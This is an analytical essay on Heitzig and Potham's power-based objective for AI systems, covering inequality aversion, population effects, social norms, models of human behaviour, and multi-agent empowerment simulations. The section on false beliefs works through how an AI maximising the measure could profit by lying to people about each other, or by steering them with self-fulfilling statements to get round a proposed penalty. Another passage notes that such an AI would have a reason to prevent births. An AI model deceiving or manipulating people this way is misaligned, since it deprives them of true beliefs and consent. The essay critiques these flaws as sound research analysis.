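Sakamoto quotes a case from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. Equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station. He is getting extremely painful shocks, and rescuers can't free him without interrupting the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes. Scanlon thinks we should rescue Jones whether a million, five million or a hundred million people are watching.

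P doesn't measure Jones's pain, but it can represent his lack of options. Suppose a rescue would take him from one option to two and each viewer from 1,024 options to 1,023. At ξ = 1, P is higher if the rescue waits until the match ends, provided more than 523,776 people are watching, so Jones has to wait in all three of Scanlon's cases. At ξ = 2, it would take about 400 million viewers to make him wait. At ξ = 3, it would take about 320 billion, so in this kind of conflict he would be rescued even if everyone alive were watching.

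A rule can prevent any number of tiny gains to others from outweighing the worst-off without giving the worst-off full priority, but only if it drops replication invariance. Fleurbaey and Tungodden proposed weights that depend on rank. For example, the weakest person's bits could count in full, with the weight halving at each rank after that. Everyone else's weights would then always add up to less than the weakest person's, whatever the size of the population. But a bit for the twenty-first weakest person would count for only about a millionth of a bit for the weakest. Sakamoto complains that such rules protect minorities too much and neglect everybody else. Such rules also violate P3, since a person's weight depends on how many others rank below them.

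Sakamoto suggests that large gains to others should outweigh one person's small loss only when a large enough share of the population, rather than a fixed number of people, receives them. He proves that this is compatible with protecting the badly off. It also requires giving up replication invariance, so whether a gain to a thousand people justifies a loss to one would depend on how many other people there are.

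### What other rules protect and give up

Two familiar rules do give the worst-off full priority. Maximin ranks outcomes only by how much power the weakest person has. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by the second weakest person, then the third, and so on. Fleurbaey, Tungodden and Vallentyne, in *On the possibility of non-aggregative priority for the worst off*, contrast leximin with a plain sum, which gives no priority to the worse off, and look for something in between. P is in between in the sense that its rankings approach those of the plain sum as ξ approaches zero and those of leximin as ξ grows without limit.

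Another possible rule forbids any change that reduces anyone's power. The table shows which of four changes each of these rules allows in a group of one weak person, who has 2 options, and nine strong people, who have 16 each.

| Change | Plain sum | P, ξ = 1 | P, ξ = 20 | Maximin | Leximin | No losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak person drops to 1, the others rise to 200 | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | No |
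| Weak person rises to 3, the others drop to 4 | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weak person stays at 2, the others rise to 32 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Indifferent | Yes | Yes |
| Weak person rises to 10, one other drops to 15 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

In the second row, full priority means that nine people lose three quarters of their options so that one person can gain a single option. P at ξ = 1 would rank this trade as an improvement only if each of the nine kept at least 13 options. At ξ = 20, P and leximin give the same results in all four rows, so a ξ high enough to protect the weak person against a million equals has most of leximin's drawbacks.

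Sakamoto shows that leximin is the only rule that satisfies four conditions, which together look much weaker than leximin itself. The first three are replication invariance, equal treatment of everyone, and the principle that a change is good if it benefits somebody and harms nobody. The fourth is that, for any given gain to a worse-off person, there is some loss so small that any number of better-off people should bear it.

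A ban on losses protects everybody, including people who have far too much. In the last row, it blocks a change that takes one of a strong person's sixteen options and gives the weak person eight. It would have protected slave owners' options as much as anyone else's. Its effects also depend on when it starts, as with the strong version of Sugden's criterion.

Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative to maximising, in which an AI system would have to keep L, their measure of aggregate long-term power, from falling, and could otherwise do as its user asked. They warn that there may be no available action that satisfies this constraint. Even when there is one, the constraint doesn't protect individuals, because it applies only to the total. In the first row, P at ξ = 1 rises even though the weak person loses their last choice, so a rule that only forbids P to fall would allow this.

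### Splitting a resource between two people

So far, the AI system has handed out options directly. Usually it would hand out something like money or time, and whether P favours an equal split then depends on how that resource turns into power.

Heitzig and Potham consider a fixed amount of a resource that an AI system can divide between two people, where an amount m gives either person f(m) bits of power. The best split is equal if each additional unit adds fewer bits than the last, the same number, or slightly more. They think constant returns are plausible for money that people use to pay others to make independent choices in their favour.

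They also tried a more detailed model, where the world has many yes-or-no features. Somebody controls each feature and sets it by flipping a coin, unless paid one unit of money to choose a particular side. A person's goal might involve one feature or dozens, and each unit of money guarantees one of those features. The equal split is still best, whether the model weights all goals equally or gives more weight to simple goals or to complicated ones.

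The result reverses when power grows fast enough with resources. If there is one unit to divide and f(m) = m², an equal split gives each person 0.25 bits, while giving everything to one person gives that person 1 bit and the other none. The total penalty is 1.68 for the equal split and 1.5 for the unequal one, so at ξ = 1 P is higher when one person gets everything. If we add a small term, 0.1 log m, that makes power drop steeply as resources approach zero, the best split gives one person about 14% and the other the rest. A larger ξ favours equality, and with f(m) = m² the equal split is better at ξ = 4.

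Giving one person all of a resource can be consistent with protecting the weak. When $100 buys a boat and $50 buys nothing, P and leximin both rank giving one person the whole $100 above an equal split, because the other person could not have done anything with $50. The m² case is worse because the person who gets nothing would have had some power under an equal split.

### Whether concentrated power could be safer

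Some people who write about very capable AI reject the premise that power should be spread out. They argue that if such AI could design weapons of mass destruction, a thousand people who each controlled a system might be more dangerous than one ruler. They also argue that a secure ruler would have no rivals to fear and so could be generous.

We can at least use P to work out what this argument requires. Suppose a thousand people have 16 options each but face some risk of a catastrophe that would leave everyone with one option. The alternative is an all-powerful ruler and no catastrophe. With ξ = 1, if the ruler leaves the other 999 people one option each, the risk of catastrophe would have to exceed 99.8% for the ruler to give the lower expected penalty. If the ruler leaves them 8 options each, a 7% risk is enough. If the ruler leaves them all 16, the expected penalty is lower with the ruler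 even if there is no risk of catastrophe.

The argument for concentrating power therefore depends mostly on predicting how one person would behave. People have 16 options while the ruler is generous, but averaging over the ruler's possible goals would bring their scores below that, as it would for the slave whose master is kind.

Heitzig and Potham also suggest that an AI system following their objective would avoid handing out dangerous means, because it would take into account the power that people would later lose if somebody used them. They do not analyze this hypothesis formally, and it requires the system to predict the harm.

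### Adding and removing people

The sum still includes the thousand people in this example even if the catastrophe kills them. This matters because every person who isn't all-powerful lowers P. Ten people with 16 options each have a P of 0.68. Adding an eleventh person with 16 options lowers P to 0.54, although nobody has lost anything. An AI system that maximised P and could influence the number of births would have a reason to prevent them.

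Deaths are easier to handle if the list of people stays fixed, because a dead person then counts as someone with no choices, which is the largest possible penalty. But if a model drops the dead from the list, P rises when the weakest person dies.

Dividing the total penalty by the number of people would stop P from falling when a typical person is born. It wouldn't change the ranking of two situations with the same population, so everything above would still hold. But adding an all-powerful person would then raise P, which violates P4, and dropping the weakest person from the list would still raise it too. Heitzig and Potham expect questions of population ethics, and of who counts as human, to come up in very large applications, but births and deaths raise these questions in small ones too.

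A fixed list also leaves open how to combine power over time. Suppose that in one village Ana always has four options and Ben has one, while in another they swap places every day. P is the same every day in both villages, so adding it up over the years gives both the same total. In an appendix, Heitzig and Potham describe the opposite order, which combines each person's power over their lifetime before combining across people. With ξ above 1, that order gives a higher value to the village where they swap. Heitzig and Potham preferred to combine across people first, mainly for practical reasons, such as having a number for each moment that an AI system can use as a reward.

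### Options that conflict

Because of P0, any two situations with the same individual scores have the same P, so P doesn't measure whether people can use their options together. As long as nobody goes for the key, everyone in Cohen's locked room has 1 bit, the same as in the room where all ten can leave. The two rooms therefore have the same P at every ξ (−2.32 at ξ = 1).

Changing what people expect from each other distinguishes the rooms but doesn't guarantee protection. When each inmate goes for the key with probability 1/2, the plain sum is higher if one of them seizes it for good. P at ξ = 1 also rates the seizure slightly better, with the total penalty falling from 9.62 to 9.50. The other nine had so little chance of leaving that losing it adds little to the penalty. At ξ = 2, P rates the seizure slightly worse.

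The bridge is another close case. Ana and Ben each have a penalty of 1/2 under the norm of fixed slots. Under the rule that gives Ana priority, her penalty is 1/3 and Ben's is 2/3. The penalties add up to 1 in both cases, so the two rules rank equally under P at ξ = 1. For any larger ξ, the fixed slots rank higher.

In a footnote, Heitzig and Potham suggest a possible remedy, which is to also measure the collective power of every group, based on the goals its members can attain together, and calculate P from all of these scores. They don't develop the idea, but we can try it on the locked room. Suppose each group adds a penalty of one over the number of outcomes it can bring about while everyone else stays put. A group of five can bring about 6 outcomes in the locked room and 32 in the open one. The penalties for all 1,023 groups add up to 185 in the locked room and 57 in the open one, so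 P is 1.7 bits higher in the open room, where everyone can leave.

Group scores would also give some credit for the safe with two keys, which counts for nothing under individual guarantees. But Schmidt's objection that there are too many groups would apply again, and the number doubles with each additional person. Each of the ten inmates belongs to 512 groups, so the formula would count what one person can do many times over. It would also need a way to weigh groups against individuals. Otherwise, a gain for many large groups could hide a loss for one person, which the aversion to inequality was supposed to prevent.

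### Power over other people's power

Some of a person's options change what other people can do. Heitzig and Potham say they did not study people's ability to influence each other's power. They expect the aversion to inequality to make an AI system less willing to give anyone the means to harm others, but the formula doesn't always have that effect.

Suppose Ana has 2 options and Ben has 16, and an assistant could give Ana a third option, a button that leaves Ben with only one. If the assistant treats her three options as equally likely, Ben loses his choice a third of the time. His individual power drops from 4 bits to 2.94, while Ana's rises from 1 bit to 1.58. The plain sum falls, so an assistant maximising it would withhold the button. But P at ξ = 1 rises from 0.83 to 1.11, because Ana started with much less power than Ben. If the button works for one day, P is still higher if Ana gets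 it when the assistant looks further ahead. A permanent effect can change the answer, because the expected penalty on the following day is already higher than it would have been without the button.

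## Building norms and expected behaviour into the measure

Whether giving Ana the button raises P depends on how often she would press it, which the example assumed was a third of the time. Every figure for individual power depends on similar assumptions about what the person would do to reach a goal and what everyone else would do meanwhile. Social norms affect these assumptions, and therefore the measure, by making people more predictable.

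### How the model represents people

In Heitzig and Potham's 2025 model, a person acts partly out of habit. With probability ν (nu), she follows a default policy, which gives the probability of each action in each situation. Norms belong in this policy, because someone who always stops at red lights doesn't weigh up the alternatives each time.

The rest of the time, she thinks about what to do. She estimates each action's chance of leading to her goal, using fixed beliefs about how other people behave. These beliefs also reflect norms, but they can be wrong. She then chooses imperfectly, using a softmax rule. She picks each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is her estimate of its chance of success. If β is 0, she is equally likely to pick any action, and if β is very large, she nearly always picks the one she thinks is best.

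Her estimates also cautiously assume that the AI system will do whatever is worst for her goal, among the actions it hasn't publicly ruled out. Heitzig and Potham include this assumption to give the AI a reason to make commitments, and don't defend it as realistic. Suppose the AI can do task A or task B, and its user has two unlabelled buttons. Since either button might do the wrong thing, she gives each a zero chance of success and presses one at random. Even if the AI secretly plans to link one button to each task, she gets the task she wants only half the time, and her individual power is −1 bit. She would have 0 bits if the AI ignored her and always did task A. If the AI commits by labelling the buttons, a user with β = 4 gets the task she wants 98% of the time and has 0.95 bits.

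Finally, the AI estimates her chances itself. It takes her choices from the previous steps, but replaces her beliefs about other people, and her pessimism about the AI, with its own predictions. The two estimates can differ a lot. Suppose Ben always crosses the bridge in the evening, but Ana, who otherwise makes no mistakes, believes he always crosses in the morning. If she wants to cross in the evening, he blocks her. If she wants to cross in the morning, she thinks she can't and picks an action at random, so she succeeds a third of the time. Even if she wants to end the day on her own side, half the time she drives onto the bridge in the morning, expecting Ben to block her, and gets across by accident. Her individual power is −1.47 bits, and telling her the truth would raise it to 1 bit.

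The 2026 version keeps this structure but specifies fewer details. Heitzig and Potham now assume only that the AI has some model of how people would act on each goal they might have. An appendix presents the habits, beliefs and softmax as one example of such a model, without the worst-case assumption. Averaging other people's behaviour over all the goals they might have is now an axiom.

The measure therefore counts each person's options one at a time, assuming the others behave as they typically do. If Ana and Ben are each equally likely to want any of the three outcomes, each has a 2/3 chance of a morning crossing. The measure counts both chances in full, even though Ana and Ben can never both cross on the same morning.

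This can badly overstate what people can do when they all want the same thing. The 2025 version draws everyone's goals independently, with every goal equally likely. On a market day, when Ana and Ben both need to be across by noon, the model would still give each of them a 2/3 chance of a morning crossing, but neither will get across if both insist on the morning. The same error would occur in an evacuation, when everyone needs the road at once. The AI could correct it by learning what people want that day, but Heitzig and Potham designed the measure to work without this information.

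### Good planners count as more powerful

Two people with the same options can have different scores if one makes fewer mistakes. With four options that each lead to a different goal, someone with β = 2 gets the option she wants 71% of the time and has an individual power of 1.02 bits. At β = 4, she gets it 95% of the time and has 1.85 bits, close to the 2 bits of someone who never makes mistakes.

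Measuring power this way makes sense because someone who can't work out which form to fill in can't get the visa, even if the law entitles her to it. In the model, β can also depend on the situation, so an AI has a reason to explain things clearly and give people time to think. Adding options would do much less, since for someone with β = 2, a menu of any length is worth at most 1.09 bits.

Allowing for mistakes also gives the AI a reason to check what people mean. In one of Heitzig and Potham's 2026 examples, a user who wants one of two things gives the wrong command 10% of the time, and each step of delay discounts success by 1%. If the AI obeys at once, she scores 0.67 bits on the measure. If it asks her to confirm, and starts again when her answers disagree, she scores 0.89 bits. A second confirmation would lower this to 0.88. An AI that maximised her empowerment would have no reason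 to ask, because empowerment doesn't account for mistakes.

But a measure that assigns poor planners less power also makes their options look less valuable. Suppose an AI has to cut one person's options from four to two. The person with β = 4 would lose 0.90 bits and the person with β = 2 only 0.38, so by the plain sum it is better to take options from the worse planner. Using P gives the same result at the recommended ξ = 1, where the total penalty rises by 0.15 if the worse planner loses the two options and by 0.24 if the better planner does. At ξ = 3, using P protects the worse planner instead.

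The AI also has to estimate β, and a mistake can make people look more powerful than they are. Raising the estimate from 2 to 4 adds 0.83 bits to the value of a four-option menu without helping anyone. Heitzig and Potham warn that training could produce convenient but inaccurate world models, and the 2025 paper singles out the parameters for human behaviour as a worry.

### Three ways of sharing the bridge

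The bridge example shows how much a norm can change these scores. The table compares the coin flips and the alternating slots (Ana in the morning, Ben in the evening) with a norm that Ana must always yield to Ben, so she must keep off the bridge in both slots in case he comes. This norm is harsher than the earlier rule that gave one person first choice, because that rule left the other person the free slot. The table assumes that neither person makes mistakes and that ζ = 2 and ξ = 1.

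| Arrangement | Ana (bits) | Ben (bits) | Sum (bits) | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No norm | 0.58 | 0.58 | 1.17 | −0.42 |
| Alternating slots | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| Ana always yields | 0 | 1.58 | 1.58 | −0.42 |

Both measures rank alternating slots highest. But the plain sum also ranks Ana's subordination above having no norm, because Ben gains a full bit and Ana had only 0.58 bits to lose. At the recommended setting, ξ = 1, P scores these two options equally. The penalties are 2/3 each without a norm, and 1 for Ana and 1/3 for Ben when she yields, so both total 4/3. P ranks having no norm higher when ξ is above 1, and subordination higher when ξ is below 1. An AI using the recommended setting would therefore see no loss in a change that takes away all of Ana's options.

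The alternating norm is even more valuable to people who make mistakes. If Ana has β = 4 and knows how Ben behaves, her score rises from 0.15 bits without a norm to 0.94 bits with alternating slots. When Ben picks his slot at random, even her best attempt to cross works only half the time. Its value is then closer to that of her other actions, so the softmax gives it a lower probability. With the norm, the right attempt works reliably, so she also chooses it more often.

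These gains depend on Ben keeping to the rule. If he crosses in the evening only 90% of the time and in the morning otherwise, Ana's score drops from 1 bit to 0.86, assuming she makes no mistakes. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Norms in the Wild* discusses the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account of what holds such rules in place. In her account, people prefer to follow a norm only if they expect others to follow it and believe others think they ought to follow it too. When both conditions hold, a norm can turn a situation where people are tempted to exploit each other into one where they mainly need to coordinate. If Ana stops expecting Ben to comply, she has less reason to keep to her own slot.

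A norm can hold in this way without being good for people. Everyone may follow a bad rule because they expect everyone else to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, philosophers often represent norms as equilibria supported by self-fulfilling expectations, and many norms are inefficient or even widely unpopular.

Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues put more emphasis on enforcement in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024), which Heitzig and Potham cite on social norms. They call behaviour normative if a conventional pattern of approval and disapproval encourages it, or discourages the alternative, among strangers as well as friends. They think such norms often prevent conflict and help people cooperate, for example by taking turns. But they point out that norms can discriminate. They cite research by Babcock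 and colleagues showing that women are more likely than men to volunteer for necessary but unrewarding tasks, to be asked to do them, and to agree. They add that people once considered slavery appropriate.

### Obedience and inability

Ana has 0 bits when she always yields, but nothing physically keeps her off the bridge. If she ignored the norm and Ben crossed every day in a random slot, she would get across half the time and have 0.58 bits. Her score is zero because the model predicts that she will yield whatever her goal is. A measure built on predicted behaviour therefore scores people who obey a norm as if they were unable to do otherwise.

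Ana's habit of yielding lowers her empowerment score even when it determines only some of her choices. Suppose Ben has gone away and the bridge is empty. Ana would have 1.58 bits if she never acted on the habit, 0.58 bits if it determined half of her choices, and 0.03 bits if it determined nine tenths of them.

If the model left out Ana's habits, the measure would credit her with options that other people would punish her for using. In one example, Ben is away for 30 days, and the neighbours would lock Ana in her house for the rest of the month if she crossed. Every possible sequence of daily outcomes counts as a goal.

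| What the model includes | Sequences she can bring about | Individual power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither her obedience nor the punishment | 3³⁰ | 47.5 |
| The punishment, but not her obedience | 61 | 5.9 |
| Her complete obedience | 1 | 0 |

The 61 sequences in the second row are staying at home all month and the 60 ways of crossing exactly once, in either slot on any of the 30 days. This row's figure seems the most informative of the three because it reflects both that she could cross and how much she would lose by doing so. But it reflects that loss only because the punishment takes away so many later options. Over a single day, her empowerment in the model would be 1.58 bits with or without the punishment, because crossing and then being locked up is still an outcome she can bring about.

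Many punishments don't take away options. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) includes frowns and gossip, along with imprisonment, among the sanctions that maintain norms. If the neighbours only frowned at Ana, a model that left out her obedience would give her nearly the full 47.5 bits, even if the frowns kept her at home for life. How readily people punish rule-breakers is also a factual question, which researchers have studied in experiments.

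Unlike individual power, empowerment isn't lowered by Ana's own habit of yielding, because it is based on the best use she could make of her actions. Other people's habits still count, because they affect what her actions can achieve. Heitzig and Potham's claim that a simple empowerment-based robot would ignore norms is therefore true only of the norms that the person herself follows. In the lock-up example, Ana's empowerment would be 5.9 bits however obedient she was.

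Leaving out people's own norms isn't always an improvement, though. If Ana would never take a neighbour's boat, individual power excludes the places she could reach in it, and a villager with fewer scruples has a higher score. The boat's owner also has more options because Ana can be trusted, although the difference in scores may seem unfair to honest people. A measure that counted taking the boat among Ana's options while assuming that nobody would steal from the owner would count the same boat twice.

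The amount Ana could gain by breaking a norm also doesn't show whether the norm is oppressive. A thief can gain a lot by breaking the norm against theft, so a test based on this gain would condemn useful norms along with oppressive ones. The test does seem to separate the good norm from the bad one in Ana's case. When Ben uses his evening slot every day, she gains nothing by breaking the alternating norm, but she would gain 0.58 bits by breaking the norm of yielding if nobody punished her.

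### When people stop wanting what they can't have

Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum both worried that people who have been deprived for a long time may learn to want only what seems possible, and then report being satisfied. Both took this as a reason to judge how well off people are by their capabilities rather than by how satisfied they say they are. Nussbaum went further and proposed a list of central capabilities that everyone should have.

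Heitzig and Potham's measure avoids part of this problem because it counts crossing the bridge as a possible goal whether or not Ana still wants to cross, so she can't raise her score by giving up on it. Heitzig and Potham also don't use a list of capabilities like Nussbaum's, partly because such lists are hard to compile.

But adaptation can still affect the score through the model of behaviour. To calculate Ana's score, the AI has to predict what she would do if she wanted to cross. If she gave up long ago, her past behaviour is poor evidence of that. A model trained on her record, or on the records of women like her, may predict that she would stay at home. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that records of people's behaviour can't provide these hypothetical chances, and that a guarantee based on modelled behaviour holds for the real person only as far as the model is accurate.

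Leibo and colleagues' 2026 theory suggests that the difficulty is widespread. They argue that people mostly follow norms automatically, by working out what someone like them does in a situation like the present one, and that society shapes people's tastes as well as their behaviour. If this is right, habit should have a large weight in any realistic model. The reason Ana yields also matters. If she yields only because she wrongly believes that Ben always needs the bridge, telling her the truth would raise her score. In Heitzig and Potham's model, the same information would not raise the score of someone who yields entirely from habit.

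One result from Ruiz-Serra and colleagues could help to tell obedience from obstruction. They split the uncertainty that remains about a person's goal after observing what happened into two parts. The first, which they call goal-policy aliasing, arises when different goals lead to the same behaviour. The second arises when different behaviour leads to the same result. Suppose Ana has three equally likely goals. If she stays at home whatever her goal, all 1.58 bits of uncertainty are of the first kind. If she tries to cross the bridge when she wants to, but Ben always follows her onto it and blocks her, all 1.58 bits are of the second kind. Her individual power is 0 bits in both cases, so the split reveals a difference that the power score doesn't. However, it can't show whether she stays at home out of respect, fear or resignation, and using it still requires knowing how she would act on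 each goal.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also propose a way to monitor an AI system in use, based on how often people achieve what they set out to do and how many possible goals each outcome satisfies. From these, they calculate a minimum for how much people's goals influence what happens. The formula assumes that all the goals are equally common. If Ana has given up on crossing and only sets out to stay at home, she always succeeds. The formula would then give her the highest possible value, 1.58 bits, even though her goals never vary and so can't influence anything.

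Heitzig and Potham (2026) suggest in their conclusion that an AI could start out ignorant of people's goals and gradually give more weight to the goals people seem to have. This might correct the error on market day, when everyone needs the morning slot. It would also give less weight to every goal that Ana has abandoned, which would bring back the problem that Sen and Nussbaum described.

### Would an AI follow norms?

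Heitzig and Potham predict that an AI maximising their measure would tend to follow norms that help people reach their goals. They argue for this from their equations and haven't tested it experimentally. The 2026 paper says the prediction comes without formal analysis.

A 2025 argument uses driving as an example. Suppose an AI shares a road with several people who expect each other to drive on the right, and collisions reduce what people can do afterwards. The AI predicts that people will drive on the right because they expect others to, so it can avoid most collisions by driving on the right too. If there is only one other driver, who has no habit of driving on either side, the AI could choose either side, as long as it commits to one so that the driver can do the same. If the driver is used to driving on the right, committing to the right works better.

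The argument is convincing for norms like this one, where everyone benefits from doing the same thing, but less reassuring when a norm benefits some people at the expense of others. Suppose an AI drives Ana's car in the village where she always yields. If it crossed without warning, it might collide with Ben, who expects an empty bridge, so the AI could keep Ana at home for the same reason it drives on the right. Switching the village to alternating slots would raise P from −0.42 to 0, but the AI would have to change several people's expectations and habits to bring that about.

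### Giving people false beliefs about each other

An AI that can change what people expect may score higher on this measure by deceiving them. Heitzig and Potham's 2025 paper illustrates this with a calculation about two hypothetical, perfectly rational people, who each have a single goal and can cooperate or defect.

| What they do | Chance that each reaches their goal |
|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3/4 each |
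| One cooperates, the other defects | 1/3 for the cooperator, 1 for the defector |
| Both defect | 1/6 each |

If you expect the other person to defect, you do better by cooperating, because a chance of 1/3 is better than 1/6. If you expect them to cooperate, you do better by defecting. So when both people have correct beliefs, one cooperates and the other defects, and P is −3.32 with ζ = 2 and ξ = 1. If the AI instead tells each of them that the other will defect, both cooperate, each has a 3/4 chance, and P rises to −1.83. The plain sum rises too, so the AI would have a reason to lie even without aversion to inequality.

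The benefit may not last, because each of them now sees the other cooperate, and if they come to expect this, both will defect next time. Their chances would then fall to 1/6 each and P to −6.17, much worse than if the AI had told the truth. To prevent this, an AI that looked ahead would have to hide what really happened from them or tell them a new lie.

Heitzig and Potham say it is debatable whether such manipulation is undesirable, since it happens only when it increases people's aggregate power. But the two people in the example didn't agree to the deception, and each had a chance of being the defector, who would have been certain to reach their goal. The measure also gives no direct weight to true beliefs. It scores truth and deception only by how much they help people reach their goals, as the truth did when Ana was wrong about Ben's slot.

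Both papers propose, as a possible remedy, a penalty for the difference between what people believe about each other and what the AI predicts they will do. The 2026 paper adds that this would encourage the AI to share its model of human behaviour with people. Heitzig and Potham don't say how large the penalty should be, and a small one wouldn't be enough. Suppose the AI measures the difference on a scale where a completely false belief scores 1 bit. The two lies in the example then score 2 bits and raise P by 1.49, so the AI still gains by lying if the penalty for each bit of difference is less than about three quarters of a bit of power.

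A heavier penalty would stop these lies, but the AI could still steer people by changing what they expect of each other. It could tell the first person that the second will defect, and tell the second that the first will cooperate. The first would then cooperate and the second would defect, so both statements would come true and the penalty would be zero. The AI would have decided which of them has a 1/3 chance of success and which is certain to succeed, and P is the same whichever one it picks.

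## Simulations of agents that each pursue their own empowerment

An AI system that uses Heitzig and Potham's measure computes everyone's power before it acts. Researchers have also simulated groups in which each agent tries only to raise its own empowerment. We can estimate how much empowerment is lost when no agent considers the group's total by comparing the empowerment these agents reach with what they could have had.

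### The bathroom and the well

Capdepuy's doctoral thesis, *Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (2010), starts with two situations simple enough to solve by hand. In the first, Ana and Ben stand outside a bathroom that holds one person. While it is empty, each can go in or stay out, so each has 1 bit of empowerment. Once Ana is inside, she still has 1 bit, because she can stay or leave, but Ben has none. The total is highest if both remain outside. But while Ana is outside, Ben can take away her bit by going in, so if she cares only about her own empowerment, she should go in first and stay there.

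The second situation replaces the bathroom with a well, which people can enter but can't leave without help. Ana and Ben now both have the most empowerment outside it, so even selfish agents stay out. But if Ben falls in, Ana has no reason to help him, because she has 1 bit of empowerment whether or not he is in the well.

Looking two steps ahead makes this worse. Suppose Ben does nothing. While he is in the well, Ana can leave him there, release him, or release him and climb in herself, which gives her three outcomes, or 1.58 bits. If he is already out, she has two outcomes, or 1 bit. She has more empowerment while he is trapped, because releasing him is one of her options.

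### Where selfish agents settle

Capdepuy next studied models in which two agents act at the same time and the results are partly random. He looked for Nash equilibria, with empowerment as the payoff.

In the competitive model, the world switches between a state that Ana mostly controls and one that Ben mostly controls. In Ana's state, one of Ben's actions lets her choose between a 20% and an 80% chance of staying there, and his other action narrows her choice to 30% or 70%. Ben narrows her choice because that makes his own state more likely to come next, and Ana does the same to him in his state. This is the only equilibrium, and it gives each of them about 0.06 bits of empowerment. Each would have about 0.15 bits if both left the other more control, so the situation is like a prisoner's dilemma.

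In the collaborative model, both agents have more control in the same state. They can usually keep the world in this good state, or return to it from the bad one, if both take the right action. There are four equilibria:

| In the good state | In the bad state | Empowerment of each agent (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Both act to stay there | Both act to leave | 0.50 |
| Both act to stay there | Neither acts to leave | 0.44 |
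| Neither acts to stay there | Both act to leave | 0.23 |
| Neither acts to stay there | Neither acts to leave | 0.16 |

Capdepuy emphasises that the best equilibrium gives both agents as much empowerment as the model allows. But nothing ensures they reach it. If neither agent is acting to stay in the good state and only Ana starts doing so, their actions clash and the good state is certain to end. Agents with identical interests can therefore get stuck with a third of the empowerment they could have.

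A third model has two mountain climbers, who can each stand at any level from 0 to 5. A climber can descend to any lower level in one step, so higher levels give more empowerment. A climber trying to go up a level succeeds 10% of the time alone and 70% of the time with help from a partner just above. Climbers who act at random have about 0.05 bits of empowerment each. When Capdepuy's search program improved each climber's behaviour in turn to raise that climber's own empowerment, it cycled between solutions such as 0.66 and 1.10 bits each. When it maximised the sum of their empowerment, it usually reached 1.55 bits each.

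Both climbers do better when the program maximises the sum of their empowerment, although Capdepuy is unsure why the search fails when each climber maximises only its own. The cause may be the search method, or the climbers may not look far enough ahead. A climber that considers only the next step can't take into account that a partner it helps up now could help it later.

### A thousand agents on a grid

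Capdepuy also placed 1,000 agents on a 100-by-100 grid. They moved one at a time and could sense how crowded the surrounding squares were. The table shows their average empowerment under three kinds of behaviour.

| How the agents move | Empowerment of each agent (bits) |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.40 |
| Each towards wherever it expects the most empowerment | 0.53 to 0.60 |
| All by one rule, chosen to give them the most empowerment | 1.38 |

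The selfish agents gained little because an agent that moved to a better place often hemmed in its neighbours. Under the shared rule, the agents formed one long line that made stripes, and this arrangement made the effects of each move easier to predict. The rule resembles a norm in this respect, but the program imposed it on every agent, and none could break it.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv ran an earlier simulation in *Maximization of Potential Information Flow as a Universal Utility for Collective Behaviour* (2007). It had 1,000 agents, each pursuing its own empowerment and repeatedly updating its behaviour based on its experience so far. The agents formed dense clusters, some surrounded by a membrane-like ring of other agents. Empowerment sometimes rose quickly as a structure formed, but every structure eventually dissolved.

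In the same paper, empowerment was highest at a medium level of crowding. The agents could sense only each other, so an agent by itself had nothing to perceive, and the result doesn't show that people need others in their way. In one of the thesis's experiments, an agent that knew exactly where everything was had the most empowerment when the other agent was absent.

### What agreeing in advance adds

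Coordination can help people share control more evenly or increase what they control together. One model in the thesis works like a staircase light with a switch at each end, where the light is on whenever the switches differ. Ana controls the light completely if Ben leaves his switch alone, but if he flips it at random, her switch doesn't affect how often the light is on. Capdepuy counts only the influence each person actually exerts, so the same bit can't be credited to both.

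Ana and Ben can each have 0.5 bits of influence over the light only if they share a signal, such as a clock, that lets them take turns. The total is still 1 bit, but the signal lets them divide it equally, much as the norm of fixed slots did at the bridge.

Another model works like a vote between two people, with a coin flip if they disagree. Together they have at most 0.5 bits of influence over the result if they vote independently, and 1 bit if they agree beforehand to vote alike. Capdepuy tested many such models with two actions per person and found none in which coordination more than doubled the total. He conjectured that it never can, but couldn't prove it.

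The extra half bit comes from the voters' shared plan. When they contribute equally, each has at most 0.19 bits of influence of their own, with or without the agreement. A sum of individual scores would therefore leave out the extra half bit, just as the sum of guarantees left out the safe with two keys.

Capdepuy, Polani and Nehaniv (2012), in *Perception-action loops of multiple agents*, conclude that agents driven by such measures tend to coordinate spontaneously under some conditions. The results of the mountain climber simulation suggest that this tendency can be weak. The climbers' actions shared 0 and 0.34 bits of information in the two selfish solutions, compared with 1.38 bits when the program maximised the sum of their empowerment. In the thesis, Capdepuy advises designers to have each agent maximise a combination of its own empowerment and that of others where competition is unavoidable.

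### Other agents as interference

Capdepuy's exact calculations require a list of every state and action, which isn't practical for bodies that move continuously. In April 2026, Shah, Polani and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, introduced a method that avoids this. They borrow the interference channel, a model of several transmitters that each try to reach their own receiver while disturbing the others. An agent's actions are a signal to its own future, and everyone else's actions are interference. In the simplest case, with only one quantity to control,

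E = ½ log₂ [ 1 + signal / (noise + interference) ]

Suppose Ana's signal has a strength of 15 and the noise in her sensor has a strength of 1. Her empowerment is ½ log₂(1 + 15/1) = 2 bits. If Ben's actions add interference with a strength of 4, her empowerment falls to ½ log₂(1 + 15/(1 + 4)) = 1 bit.

With many agents, each one's best way of acting depends on what the others do, so the algorithm lets them take turns:

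1. It predicts what will happen if nobody acts, and how a small push by each agent would change every agent's future.
2. One agent spreads a limited budget of effort over its possible pushes. It treats the others' pushes as noise and puts its effort where its own will stand out most.
3. The next agent does the same, and they keep taking turns until nobody's spread changes. This is a Nash equilibrium, and the algorithm now calculates each agent's empowerment.
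4. Each agent takes the action that most increases its empowerment at the next moment, and the process starts again.

Under certain conditions, agents that take turns always reach the same equilibrium, wherever they start. The method is approximate because it assumes that the effects of small pushes add up.

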